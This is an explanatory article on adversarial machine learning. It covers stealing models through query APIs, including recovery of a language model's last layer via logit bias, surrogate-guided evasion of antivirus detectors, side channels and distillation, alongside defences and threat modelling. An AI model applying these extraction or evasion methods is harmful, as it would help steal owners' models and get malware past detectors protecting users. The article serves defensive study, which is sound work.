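# Attacks that steal AI models, evade AI-based detectors or serve state espionage: how they work and how to defend against them

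## What the attacks are and how to decide which ones matter

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the way machine-learning systems compute, and of defences against them. An attacker who can only send a model inputs and read its answers may still be able to copy it or find an input it misjudges. The research began with spam filters. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classification of such attacks, two groups showed in 2004 that altered messages could get past simple filters. Around 2013, two more groups independently found a general method that also worked on neural networks. Companies have since built malware detectors, identity checks and commercial language models on the same machine-learning techniques, and those systems have the same weakness.

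### What a model is and what an outsider sees

A trained model is a function. It takes an input x (a photograph, a program file, a passage of text) and passes it through a series of layers, each with its own learned numbers, the weights. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, write the whole as

F(x) = fₙ(θₙ, fₙ₋₁(θₙ₋₁, … f₁(θ₁, x)))

where fᵢ is the i-th layer and θᵢ its weights. During training, a developer runs the model on a large set of examples and adjusts the weights, a little at a time, to shrink its errors. Then the weights stay fixed. Running the finished model on new inputs is inference, and anyone who holds the weights can do it.

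The last layer of a classifier produces logits, one raw score for each possible output. A standard formula turns a logit zᵢ into a probability, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). If a malware detector gives a file a logit of 2 for "malicious" and 0 for "harmless", the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. A language model does the same calculation for each word fragment it adds to its answer, with one logit for every fragment in its vocabulary. Many systems release only the label, the name of the most likely class. An outsider learns less per query from labels than from probabilities, which is why some owners hide the scores.

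Most outsiders reach a model through an API, which lets customers send inputs to a hosted model and receive its outputs. This gives them black-box access, and what they can learn depends on their query budget, the number of inputs they can send. White-box access means having the weights and code. A thief who copies the file from the developer's server has white-box access, and the owner of a phone or camera that runs the model locally may have it too, if they can get past whatever protects the file. An attacker with the weights can calculate how the output will respond to any change in the input, while a black-box attacker has to infer this from trials.

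A detector's true positive rate is the share of malicious items that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags by mistake. Suppose a detector with rates of 99% and 0.1% scans a million files, of which 1,000 are malicious. It catches 990 of them and raises 999 false alarms, so about half its alarms are wrong. The vendor could catch more by lowering the score threshold for flagging a file, but the false alarms would multiply. Since the vendor can't lower the threshold very far, an attacker only has to push a file's score below it.

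### What attackers want

Some attackers want to change an application's decisions. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, an identity-checking service that several US states used for unemployment claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or held up pictures and videos of someone else. US prosecutors later said a man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the face check as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

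Evading an AI-based detector is a special case of this in which the altered input must still work; malware, for example, must still run. Researchers found a universal way to evade the malware detector of the security company Cylance, meaning that one trick worked for many different files.

A separate aim is to copy a model for reuse. Tramèr and colleagues first did this to several online machine-learning services, reconstructing models from the answers to their queries, and in 2026 developers of commercial language models reported campaigns to copy their models. The remaining aim is to recover a model's training data. Researchers have extracted fragments of copyrighted *New York Times* articles from language models by supplying one sentence and letting the model continue.

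Ordinary hacking can achieve most of these goals more directly. An intruder who steals an administrator's password and downloads the weights has a perfect copy without making any queries. A copy made through an API is an approximation based on a very small sample of the model's answers, unless the model is simple enough to solve algebraically. Recording a model's answer to every possible 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image, with 256 shades per pixel, would take 256⁷⁸⁴ queries, a number with almost 1,900 digits.

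### How NIST and MITRE sort the attacks

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by five properties, including the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens and the attacker's goal. The system may be predictive (it classifies or forecasts) or generative (it produces text or images). During training, an attacker who controls some of the data or code can poison the model. After deployment, the usual attacks are evasion and the extraction of information. The attacker's goal may be to break availability, integrity (whether the outputs are right) or privacy. For generative systems, the goal may also be misuse, which means getting round the limits that the owner has put on the model. Copying a model counts as a privacy attack, as does recovering personal data.

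The other two properties, the attacker's capabilities and knowledge, matter most to a defender. An attacker may be able to access the training data, the model itself, its source code, the inputs at deployment, or only the query interface. Knowledge ranges from white-box to black-box, with grey-box cases such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its weights. White-box attackers are rare in practice, but Vassilev and colleagues recommend testing against them as the worst case.

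This scheme doesn't cover break-ins to the computers that host a model, because NIST leaves those to conventional cybersecurity. That makes sense for classifying a research field, but an owner who planned defenses from the scheme alone would overlook theft of the model file.

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that does research for the government, fills the gap with a catalogue called ATLAS. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of conventional hacking techniques, and groups attacks by tactic, roughly the steps of an intrusion. In the July 2026 data, MITRE (2026) lists 16 tactics, of which 14 have a counterpart in ATT&CK, such as stealing credentials, moving through the network and exfiltration. The two specific to AI are gaining access to a model and "staging", in which the attacker prepares by training a stand-in for the target or crafting inputs. MITRE warns that staging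 is hard to counter because some of it happens offline.

ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise (a rehearsed attack) or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* counts 178 techniques in the catalogue, so a defender needs a way to prioritize them. The grades do not measure how often attacks happen, and an attack that no victim noticed or reported cannot be graded "realized". They are therefore better for deciding which techniques to look at first than for ruling any out.

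### How a copy becomes a weapon

Neither scheme shows very clearly how one attack can enable another. An attacker who wants to fool a model can first build a surrogate, a private copy of it, and use white-box methods to find an altered input that fools the copy. The attacker then sends that input to the real target. This is called a transfer attack, and it often succeeds because two models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between classes.

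Papernot and colleagues showed that an attacker can fool a model using only the labels it returns. (Their experiment used no scores, although the NIST report describes the queries as score-based.) They had MetaMind, an online service, train a model to read handwritten digits, and then attacked it as outsiders. They drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, had MetaMind's model label them, and trained a surrogate on the result. They then found the directions in which the surrogate's answers changed fastest, generated new images in those directions, had MetaMind's model label them, and trained the surrogate again. After six rounds they had 6,400 labelled images and a surrogate that read only 67% of test digits correctly. MetaMind's model, which was right about 95% of the time on normal images, misjudged 78.72% of the images they had altered to fool the surrogate. With a second surrogate, which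 started from 150 images in a public test set and reached 81% accuracy, that figure rose to 84.24%.

A mediocre copy of the target model was therefore enough for the attack. In another test, on traffic signs, a less accurate surrogate worked as well as more accurate ones, or slightly better. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that with only 800 queries, the attack made models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassify 96.19% and 88.94% of altered inputs. However, these were small models that the researchers had set up on their own accounts, and the digits were altered fairly heavily, though still readable. The results don't show that a hardened commercial product would be as easy to fool.

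For years, the evidence was mixed on whether malware altered to fool a stand-in model would also evade antivirus products. *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020) altered 200 malware samples to fool a decision-tree model and found that the changes cut the detection rates of several leading products sharply, far more than random changes did. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) used the same type of stand-in, but its two trained methods evaded the leading products only 2.31% and 2.61% of the time, less often than a program that altered files at random. These results suggest that a stand-in that has never seen the target's answers is unreliable.

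Surrogates built from the product's own verdicts do far better. In *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built one for each of 11 real antivirus products, using only the product's yes-or-no answers. The surrogates agreed with the products 97.43% of the time, and malware altered with their help evaded detection 83.78% of the time on average. Seven months later, agreement had dropped by only 1.59%. The study covered the scanning of files at rest, but antivirus products also monitor how programs behave as they run, so 83.78% is not the success rate for infections. The study also focused on malware whose detection depends on a few short stretches of the file, though this was about 93% of the samples.

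Yang and colleagues add that a surrogate can agree with its target almost always and still be a poor guide to evading it, if it has learned the target's verdicts without learning what they depend on. Weak surrogates did work against MetaMind, so percentage agreement can either overstate or understate the danger, and an owner has to test the transfer attack itself.

### Listing the threats

Nobody can test for everything, so the first job is a list. It has four steps:

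1. Write down the assets: the weights, the training data, the correctness of the model's decisions, and any secret details of its design.
2. For each asset, name the plausible attackers. A competitor, a criminal, a state and an insider cover most cases.
3. For each attacker, record the access (labels, scores, generated text or the file itself) and the query budget, counting what they could send through several accounts or on a copy of the product at home.
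4. Estimate what success would cost the owner, and what the attempt would cost the attacker by the cheapest route.

People tend to skip the last part of step 4. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation. Spending money on a defence against sophisticated mathematics is a mistake if a wig or a blurred logo is enough to evade the detector.

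Here is how the list might look for a company that sells a malware detector and for one that hosts a language model.

| Owner | Attacker | Access | Query budget | Loss if the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector vendor | Criminal | A licensed copy; verdicts only | Almost unlimited offline | Malware passes at many customers until an update |
| Detector vendor | Competitor | A licensed copy; verdicts only | Almost unlimited offline | A rival saves on research |
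| Detector vendor | State | A licensed copy, perhaps stolen code | Almost unlimited offline | Quiet intrusions at a few chosen victims |
| Detector vendor | Insider | Weights and detection rules | Not needed | White-box attacks by any buyer |
| Language-model provider | Competitor | API accounts; text | Whatever it can pay for | A rival catches up at a discount |
| Language-model provider | Criminal | API account; text | Hundreds to thousands | Harmful use, or leaked private data |
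| Language-model provider | State | API, or a break-in | Large, or not needed | Permanent loss of the weights |
| Language-model provider | Insider | The weights file | Not needed | Permanent loss of the weights |

A detector vendor should worry about criminals first. It needs to protect the accuracy of the detector's verdicts, and a copied model matters mainly because attackers can practise evasion on it. Query limits offer only limited protection. Yang and colleagues needed an average of 66.53 queries and 1.91 seconds for each malware sample, and used about 120,000 samples. A cloud service ought to notice the resulting eight million or so queries per product, but they take under three days of computing on a machine the vendor never sees. Hiding scores also helps little, since yes-or-no answers were enough for the attack. The vendor should focus on testing the product against surrogate-guided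 evasion, keeping part of the detection on its own servers, and releasing updates sooner after new evasion techniques appear. Protecting against the recovery of training data can wait, unless the training set includes customers' private files.

A language-model provider has a harder time ranking attacks, because its worst loss and its most likely loss come from different ones. The worst is theft of the weights, because the thief can run the model indefinitely and the provider cannot recall it, which is also why a state might attempt a break-in. Query limits do not prevent this theft, so the defence is conventional security around the file and the people who can reach it. The most likely loss is copying through the API, which requires only accounts and money. The copy is partial and the copier still has to pay for training, but the provider cannot lower query limits to a safe level without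 also cutting off large honest customers. Vassilev and colleagues list query limits and the detection of suspicious queries among the available defences, but warn that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get round them. A competitor with a budget for training models is that kind of attacker. Criminals looking for one forbidden answer or a leaked address need so few queries that volume limits will hardly affect them, so against them the provider has to test what the model can be made to give out.

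## Checking whether a model's answers reveal its weights or design

A model's weights determine its answers, so every answer carries some information about the weights. How much an outsider can do with it depends on the type of model and on what the API returns. A few hundred answers can be enough to calculate every weight of a simple model, whereas researchers who attacked commercial language models got only the last layer. (Training a new model on the answers is a different attack, and usually an easier one, since the copier never learns the original weights.)

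### Solving for the weights of a simple model

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, began with logistic regression, one of the simplest models that companies sell access to. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant called the bias, and squeezes the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

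An attacker who sees the probability p can compute ln(p / (1 − p)), which equals w·x + b. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in the weights w and the bias b. A model with d inputs has d weights and one bias, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to recover them all.

Suppose the weights are 2 and −1 and the bias is 0.5. An attacker can recover the whole model with three queries. The input (0, 0) returns 0.622, which converts to 0.5, the bias. The input (1, 0) returns 0.924, which converts to 2.5, and subtracting the bias leaves the first weight, 2. The input (0, 1) returns 0.378, which converts to −0.5, and subtracting the bias leaves the second weight, −1. If the API rounded its probabilities to one decimal place, the same queries would give weights of 1.79 and −0.81 and a bias of 0.41, and more queries would reduce the errors.

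Tramèr and colleagues tried this on Amazon's machine-learning service, using models they had trained in their own accounts. They needed 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy a model that recognized digits, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested. On another service, BigML, they copied decision trees, which sort an input through a series of questions until it reaches an endpoint. Equation solving doesn't work on trees, so they used the confidence score, which often differs between endpoints and so shows which one an input reached. An attacker can then change one feature of the input at a time to find where the questions divide the data. Copying the larger tree took 4,013 queries, which would have cost about two dollars at the minimum price Google then set for such services, $0.50 per thousand queries.

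Hiding the scores gives only limited protection. Using labels alone, Tramèr and colleagues built copies that matched several types of model on more than 99% of possible inputs, though this took up to 100 times as many queries. At that rate, an attack that needs 650 queries with scores would need up to 65,000 without them, which a busy customer might send in a day. The owner of a linear model should assume that anyone who can query it can copy it.

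### Finding the kinks in a neural network

Most research on recovering neural networks concerns those built from ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The output of a network of these neurons is piecewise linear, meaning it follows a straight line until a neuron switches on or off, where the slope changes abruptly.

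The smallest possible case is a network with one neuron, such as f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x − 1). The neuron has a weight of 2 and a bias of −1, and the next layer multiplies its output by 3. An attacker who knows that there is one neuron queries x = 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 and gets 0, 0, 0.6 and 1.2. The first two points lie on a flat line and the last two on a line with a slope of 6, and the lines meet at x = 0.5. The neuron therefore switches on at 0.5, so its bias is −0.5 times its weight, and the two weights multiply to 6, the slope.

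The attacker can't learn from any number of queries that the weights are 2 and 3, because 6·ReLU(x − 0.5) and ReLU(6x − 3) give the same output as the original for every x. This doesn't protect the owner, since any of the three versions does the same job.

When a model has several inputs, the attacker measures how much the slope changes along each one. If a neuron's weights are 2 and −1, the changes are in the ratio 2 to −1, whatever the later layers do to the neuron's output. The result is the neuron's weights and bias up to an unknown scale, which researchers call its signature.

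The sign of that scale is harder to find. A kink where the slope rises by 6 might come from a neuron that switches on or off as x increases, because 3·ReLU(2x − 1) = 3·ReLU(1 − 2x) + 6x − 3. In this example, the attacker can tell which it is from the flat stretch. In a larger network, other neurons add slopes on both sides of the kink, so the attacker needs a separate method to find each sign. Once they have a layer's signatures and signs, they can calculate its output for any input, treat that output as the input to the next layer, and repeat the process.

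### How far these attacks have come

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, turned this idea into an efficient attack. They borrowed from cryptanalysis, where an attacker feeds chosen inputs to a cipher to work out its key. They copied a digit-reading network with one hidden layer and about 100,000 parameters so closely that the copy's output differed from the original's by at most 2⁻²⁵, or about 0.00000003. The attack took 2²¹·⁵ queries (about three million) and less than an hour. They assumed the attacker knew the network's architecture, could send any numbers as input, and received full scores calculated with 64-bit precision.

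Their method found signs by trying combinations, whose number doubles with every neuron in a layer. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2023) replaced this search with a method whose running time grows as a power of the network's size ("polynomial time") rather than exponentially. They demonstrated it in 30 minutes on a 256-core computer, using a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters.

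The faster method fell short of a full theft because it assumed that the attacker already had the signatures, and the existing way of getting those could barely handle three layers (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2026, *Navigating the Deep*). One obstacle is that many neurons in the preceding layer are off at any given kink, so the kink gives no information about the weights attached to them. Another is that kinks from later layers get mixed in with those of the layer under attack. Liu and colleagues overcame both problems and recovered at least eight layers from start to finish on networks trained to classify digits or small photographs, though they still needed the raw scores.

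A service that returns only labels hides the slopes completely. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) shows how to extract a network without them. An attacker can locate the boundary between two labels, say "dog" and "car", by taking an input of each kind and repeatedly halving the distance between them. The boundary is flat except where a neuron switches, and there it bends. The attacker can reconstruct the signatures by following the boundary from bend to bend. To find a sign, they move away from a bend in both directions and measure how far they get before a neuron in a later layer switches. This tends to happen sooner on the side where the target neuron is active, because its changing output affects the layers after it. Later neurons change only about 1.2 times as fast on that side, so the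 attacker takes a majority vote over many bends.

The test network had 935,370 parameters and 832 neurons in four hidden layers, and the method found every sign correctly. But the researchers assumed perfect recovery of all earlier layers when they attacked each new one, calculated slopes from the network's own weights instead of through queries, and ignored the time needed to sort the bends by neuron, which they said would take weeks if done naively. They therefore showed that labels contain enough information to recover a network of this size, but not that an outsider could do so using queries alone.

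Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, also challenged the theoretical claim, which assumes that an attacker can find bends for every neuron with a reasonable number of queries. In the 20-layer networks they trained, some neurons were almost always on or almost always off, and the chance of catching the most extreme ones in their rarer state shrank exponentially with depth. An attacker limited to a million queries will probably never notice a neuron that switches once in a billion inputs. The attacker can ignore that neuron if it is nearly always off, because it contributes almost nothing, but if it is nearly always on, it affects nearly every answer, and leaving it out introduces errors into all the later layers.

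They also offered a repair that keeps the attack working, although the original claim is false as stated. The ReLU in an always-on neuron does nothing, so the attacker can fold the neuron's weights into those of the next layer and recover the combination. The resulting copy gives the right answers unless the neuron switches off, which almost never happens.

In September 2026 the same three researchers reported the first complete recovery of trained deep networks using only queries that return labels (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*). Instead of walking along the boundary to find the signs, their method calculates them from bends the attacker has already collected, so this step takes no extra queries. Their copies agreed with the originals on 98.5% to 100% of random inputs. The networks were tiny, with four or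 six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, yet the attack needed about 5.3 billion queries for the shallower networks and 106 billion for the deeper ones. The shallower ones have only about 13,500 parameters, so the attack used nearly 400,000 queries per parameter. The 2020 attack needed about 30 per parameter, but it had access to full scores and targeted networks with only one hidden layer.

Two other papers attack small convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extended label-only recovery to one such network and made the sorting of bends much faster. *End-to-End Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks…* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) recovered networks whose predictions matched the originals every time, when the attacker already knows the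 architecture.

Hiding the scores of a small ReLU network makes exact recovery far harder but not impossible. An online service can refuse to answer billions of queries, though a vendor can't if its model runs on the customer's own machine.

### A training defence that lasted a year

At the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, Ashley Kurian and Aydin Aysu of North Carolina State University presented the first defence designed specifically against these attacks. It changes the training of the model and leaves the API alone. To the usual measure of the model's errors, their method, TraintoDefend, adds a penalty for differences between neurons in the same layer:

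loss = task loss + λ · Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

Here wᵢ and wⱼ are the weights of two neurons, the sum runs over chosen pairs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers hoped that similar neurons would switch at nearly the same point, so that an attacker measuring a kink would get a blend of several neurons and couldn't separate them. According to the AlphaGalileo press release *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI*, the penalty changed accuracy by less than 1%, and models that had previously been broken in under four hours withstood attacks lasting days.

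In *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (November 2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues showed that the defence had worked for a different reason. They examined six protected networks and found that the neurons still switched separately. At the three smallest step sizes they tried, none of the hundreds of thousands of measurements crossed two neurons' switching points. The attack had failed later, when it sorted the kinks by neuron. It assigned two kinks to the same neuron if about ten of the 784 weights matched. This rule is safe for an ordinary network, but in a protected one it grouped all the neurons together.

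Wu and colleagues changed the rule to compare all the observed weights and the bias. This raised recovery of the first layer's signatures from 0% to 100% on all six networks, which were unchanged. They stopped at the first layer, so they haven't shown a complete theft of a protected model. However, the defence's designers recommend applying it to the first layer, and an owner who follows that advice has no extra protection in later layers. The original tests measured how well the defence stopped an attacker who didn't know about it, which is much easier than stopping one who does.

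Rounding the scores has a similar weakness. It hides the small differences that the 2020 attack relied on, but an attacker can measure the slope between inputs that are farther apart. In the example above, f(1) = 3 and f(11) = 63, which gives the slope of 6 even if the API returns only whole numbers. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja in which an attack adapted in this way recovered models despite the rounding.

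### Why language models are harder to recover

In the press release, Aysu notes that ChatGPT is a neural network too, which might leave readers thinking that these attacks threaten it. They don't, at least in their present form. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, list the reasons:

- A language model takes tokens (words or word fragments) as input. An attacker can't increase a word by 0.001 to measure a slope.
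- Its neurons use functions other than ReLU, so the sharp kinks that the attacks look for are missing.
- It contains components such as attention, which combines information from different parts of the text, that the attacks have no way to handle.
- Its API returns scores with limited precision.
- It is vastly larger. LLaMA 65B, an openly released model from 2023, has over 50,000 times as many parameters as the 1.2-million-parameter network described above.

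Some of these obstacles also protect more ordinary models. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the query attacks generally rely on 64-bit arithmetic and small, simple architectures, so they don't apply to the larger 16-bit image networks it studies.

### Stealing the last layer of a language model

Carlini and colleagues avoided these obstacles by starting from the model's last layer instead of the first. The earlier layers of a language model reduce the text to a list of h numbers, where h is the model's hidden width. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix W to get one logit for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. LLaMA models, for example, have 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192, so each answer is a list of 32,000 logits that depends on only a few thousand numbers.

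Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of four tokens, and an attacker sees these logits for three prompts:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Prompt B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Prompt C | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Row C is twice row B minus row A, so it adds no new information. If every further prompt also gives a combination of A and B, the table has a rank of 2 and the hidden width is 2. On a real model, rounding errors make these combinations inexact, so the attacker calculates the table's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and counts how many come before a sudden drop. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the method gave 2,047.

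The same calculation recovers the last layer, W, up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix. As with the 2 and 3 in the ReLU example, an attacker can't tell which version of W the model uses, because the earlier layers could always compensate for the difference.

No commercial API that the researchers knew of returned complete logits. But OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a "logit bias" to raise or lower any token's score. An attacker could raise four unlikely tokens into the top five, compare them with a fifth, subtract the known bias, and repeat this with the next four. Finding the width, h, requires slightly more than h tokens and slightly more than h prompts, not the whole vocabulary. For a width of 2,048, this is about 4.2 million scores, or roughly a million queries at four scores each.

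With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tested five of its models:

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

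OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right. The researchers extracted the full last layer only from ada and babbage, then deleted the data. They describe no immediate practical use for a stolen last layer, but its width gives a competitor a clue to the model's total size, which commercial providers often keep secret.

Google's PaLM-2 was open to the same attack. After the researchers warned them, Google and OpenAI changed their APIs in ways that blocked the attack or made it more expensive. OpenAI had already removed an option that would have made the attack even cheaper by returning log-probabilities for the words in a customer's prompt. Hiding log-probabilities isn't enough if customers can still set a logit bias. An attacker can adjust the bias until one token just overtakes another, which reveals the difference between their scores. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries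 per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when log-probabilities are available.

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to get from the last layer to the one before it, and the 2026 extraction papers described above still deal with small ReLU networks. So this kind of attack is only known to expose a language model's width and last layer. API options change often, though, and a provider can test for this leak itself. Using an ordinary customer account, it collects logits for more prompts than the model's hidden width, calculates the singular values, and checks whether they drop sharply at the true width.

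### Measuring the device instead of the answers

Someone who holds the device that runs a model has another source of information. A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers it is processing. An attacker can feed in known inputs, guess a weight, predict how the power use should vary if the guess is right, and see which guess best fits the measurements. Security researchers call such unintended signals side channels, and they have long used them to extract keys from encryption chips. (If the attacker can simply read the weights file from the device's storage, none of this is necessary.)

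Neural network weights seem harder to extract by power analysis than encryption keys, as the title *ML Models Are Not Ciphers: Power Analysis for Weight Extraction Is Harder Than You Think* suggests. Side-channel attacks also recover weights less precisely than query attacks. Carlini and colleagues report that their 2020 query attack was 2²⁰ (about a million) times as precise as an earlier side-channel attack. The difference matters less for large commercial models, which typically store each weight in just 4 or 8 bits, because a thief doesn't need more precision than the original has.

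Side channels may be most useful when combined with queries. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* describes work by Coqueret and colleagues, who used electromagnetic measurements to tell whether individual ReLU neurons were on or off. A query attacker otherwise has to infer this from kinks, and measuring it directly allowed Coqueret and colleagues to attack networks that are not fully connected. Side channels can also reveal the architecture, which the query attacks assume is already known. Models on shared servers are at risk as well as those on devices in customers' hands. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which an attacker on the same server as a model recovered the sizes of all its hidden layers. An owner who rents shared hardware should ask the provider whether other customers can run programs on the same machine.

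### What to withhold

For a linear model or a decision tree, withholding outputs only delays an attacker from recovering the model, and the owner should decide whether it is still worth offering if rivals have it. Withholding outputs helps more for a small neural network, where an attacker who sees only labels needs billions of queries. For a language model, the owner should first restrict requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities, since the combination makes the attack ten times cheaper and few customers are likely to need it.

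| Output or option | What an attacker gains from it | What users lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact confidence scores | Weights of linear models in d + 1 queries; slopes of ReLU networks | They can't set their own thresholds or send doubtful cases to a person |
| Extra decimal places in scores | Fewer queries and a more exact copy | Very little, but the protection is weak |
| Answers to incomplete inputs | Faster recovery of decision trees | Customers with missing data must fill the gaps themselves |
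| Logit bias and log-probabilities in one request | The cheapest route to a language model's last layer | They must choose one or the other for each request |
| Logit bias on its own | The same layer, at about ten times the cost | They lose fine control over wording; a list of banned tokens would restore some of it |
| Log-probabilities of the prompt | Many sets of scores from a single query | They can't measure how likely the model finds an existing text |
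| Exact logits, without added noise | A clear drop in the singular values | Noise strong enough to hide the drop may make the answers less useful |
| Number and size of layers | The starting point for query attacks on ReLU networks | Outside researchers and auditors find the model harder to assess |

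## Estimating how well a model can be copied by training on its answers

An outsider who can't recover a language model's weights can still use its answers to train another model to respond similarly, a technique called distillation. The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the model trained on them is the student. In an attack, the student is the attacker's surrogate. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) named the technique and used it to shrink large models into ones that are cheaper to run. AI developers still do this with their own models. Distillation becomes an attack when the teacher's owner hasn't agreed to it.

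The copier's work has five steps:

1. Choose the questions. They may come from public datasets or real users, or the copier may have a language model write more questions like a few examples. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) separates the query budget (total calls) from the data budget (distinct prompts). Sending 1,000 prompts ten times each uses 10,000 queries but covers only 1,000 questions.
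2. Collect the teacher's answers, along with anything else the API returns.
3. Filter out answers that look broken or wrong.
4. Fine-tune the student, which means adjusting the weights of an existing model, often one that anyone can download, until the teacher's answers become more likely.
5. Evaluate the student on questions that it did not see in training.

Step 3 seems to matter less than one might expect. In *Stepwise-Querying* (2026), students trained on all the collected answers did better than students trained only on those with a correct result. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues gave more weight to the answers that seemed most useful to the student. With an ordinary teacher, this gave a score of 56.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, while weighting all but one of the answers equally gave 58.0%.

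### What the student sees

Hinton and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible output, which they called soft targets. Suppose an image classifier gives a handwritten 2 logits of 10 for "2", 4 for "3" and 1 for "7". The probabilities are 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.01%. The small ones contain useful information (this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7), but they are too small to affect training much. The remedy is to divide the logits by a number T, the temperature, before converting them:

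pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At T = 5 the same logits give 68%, 21% and 11%. The student calculates its own probabilities qᵢ at the same temperature, and training minimizes

loss = −T² Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ

The factor T² makes up for the smaller training signal at high temperatures. If the copier also knows the right answers, they can add a second, lower-weighted term that rewards the student for getting them right. An attacker who sees only ordinary probabilities can soften them afterwards, because their logarithms equal the logits up to a constant. Rounding the probabilities to two decimal places would turn the small ones into zeros.

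Soft targets can help a model learn well from a small dataset. Hinton and colleagues trained a speech model on 3% of its usual data. It classified 44.5% of test frames correctly when trained with ordinary labels and 57.0% with soft targets, close to the 58.9% of a model trained on all the data. In another test, they removed every 3 from the data used to train a digit-reading student. After they corrected one bias setting, the student recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, because it had learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to 3 when classifying other digits.

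A language-model API normally returns only text. In principle the student should match the teacher's probability for every possible answer, but there are far too many to list. Kim and Rush, in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), therefore had the teacher generate one likely answer to each input and trained the student on that. As *Accurate Knowledge Distillation with n-best Reranking* (2023) explains, this replaces the sum over all answers with a single term:

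loss = −ln P(y | x)

Here y is the teacher's answer to the question x, and P is the probability that the student assigns to it. Training on y alone leaves out the other answers the teacher might have given. For example, if the teacher would continue a sentence with "is" 60% of the time, "was" 30% and "remains" 10%, the copier sees one of these words and trains the student as though it were the only choice. The copier could find the others by sending more queries.

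How much this loss matters depends on the task. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared text-only training with two methods that use the teacher's probabilities. On maths and common-sense questions, the three did not differ significantly on average. For open-ended instructions, those two methods helped a great deal, while text-only training gave no significant gain. Hiding probabilities therefore offers little protection to a model whose main value is solving problems with definite answers.

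### Accuracy and fidelity

A copy can be good in two different ways. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, define them roughly as follows:

accuracy = Pr[copy's answer = correct answer]

fidelity = Pr[copy's answer = target's answer]

If a target and its copy each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly, their accuracy is equal, but the copy's fidelity to the target could be anywhere from 80%, if they never miss the same question, to 100%, if they give the same wrong answers.

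Someone building a rival product wants the copy to be accurate, without the target's mistakes, while someone using it to practice evasion wants fidelity, meaning that the copy reproduces the target's answers, including the mistakes they hope to exploit. The copy also has to match the target on the inputs they plan to use, such as altered files for a malware detector.

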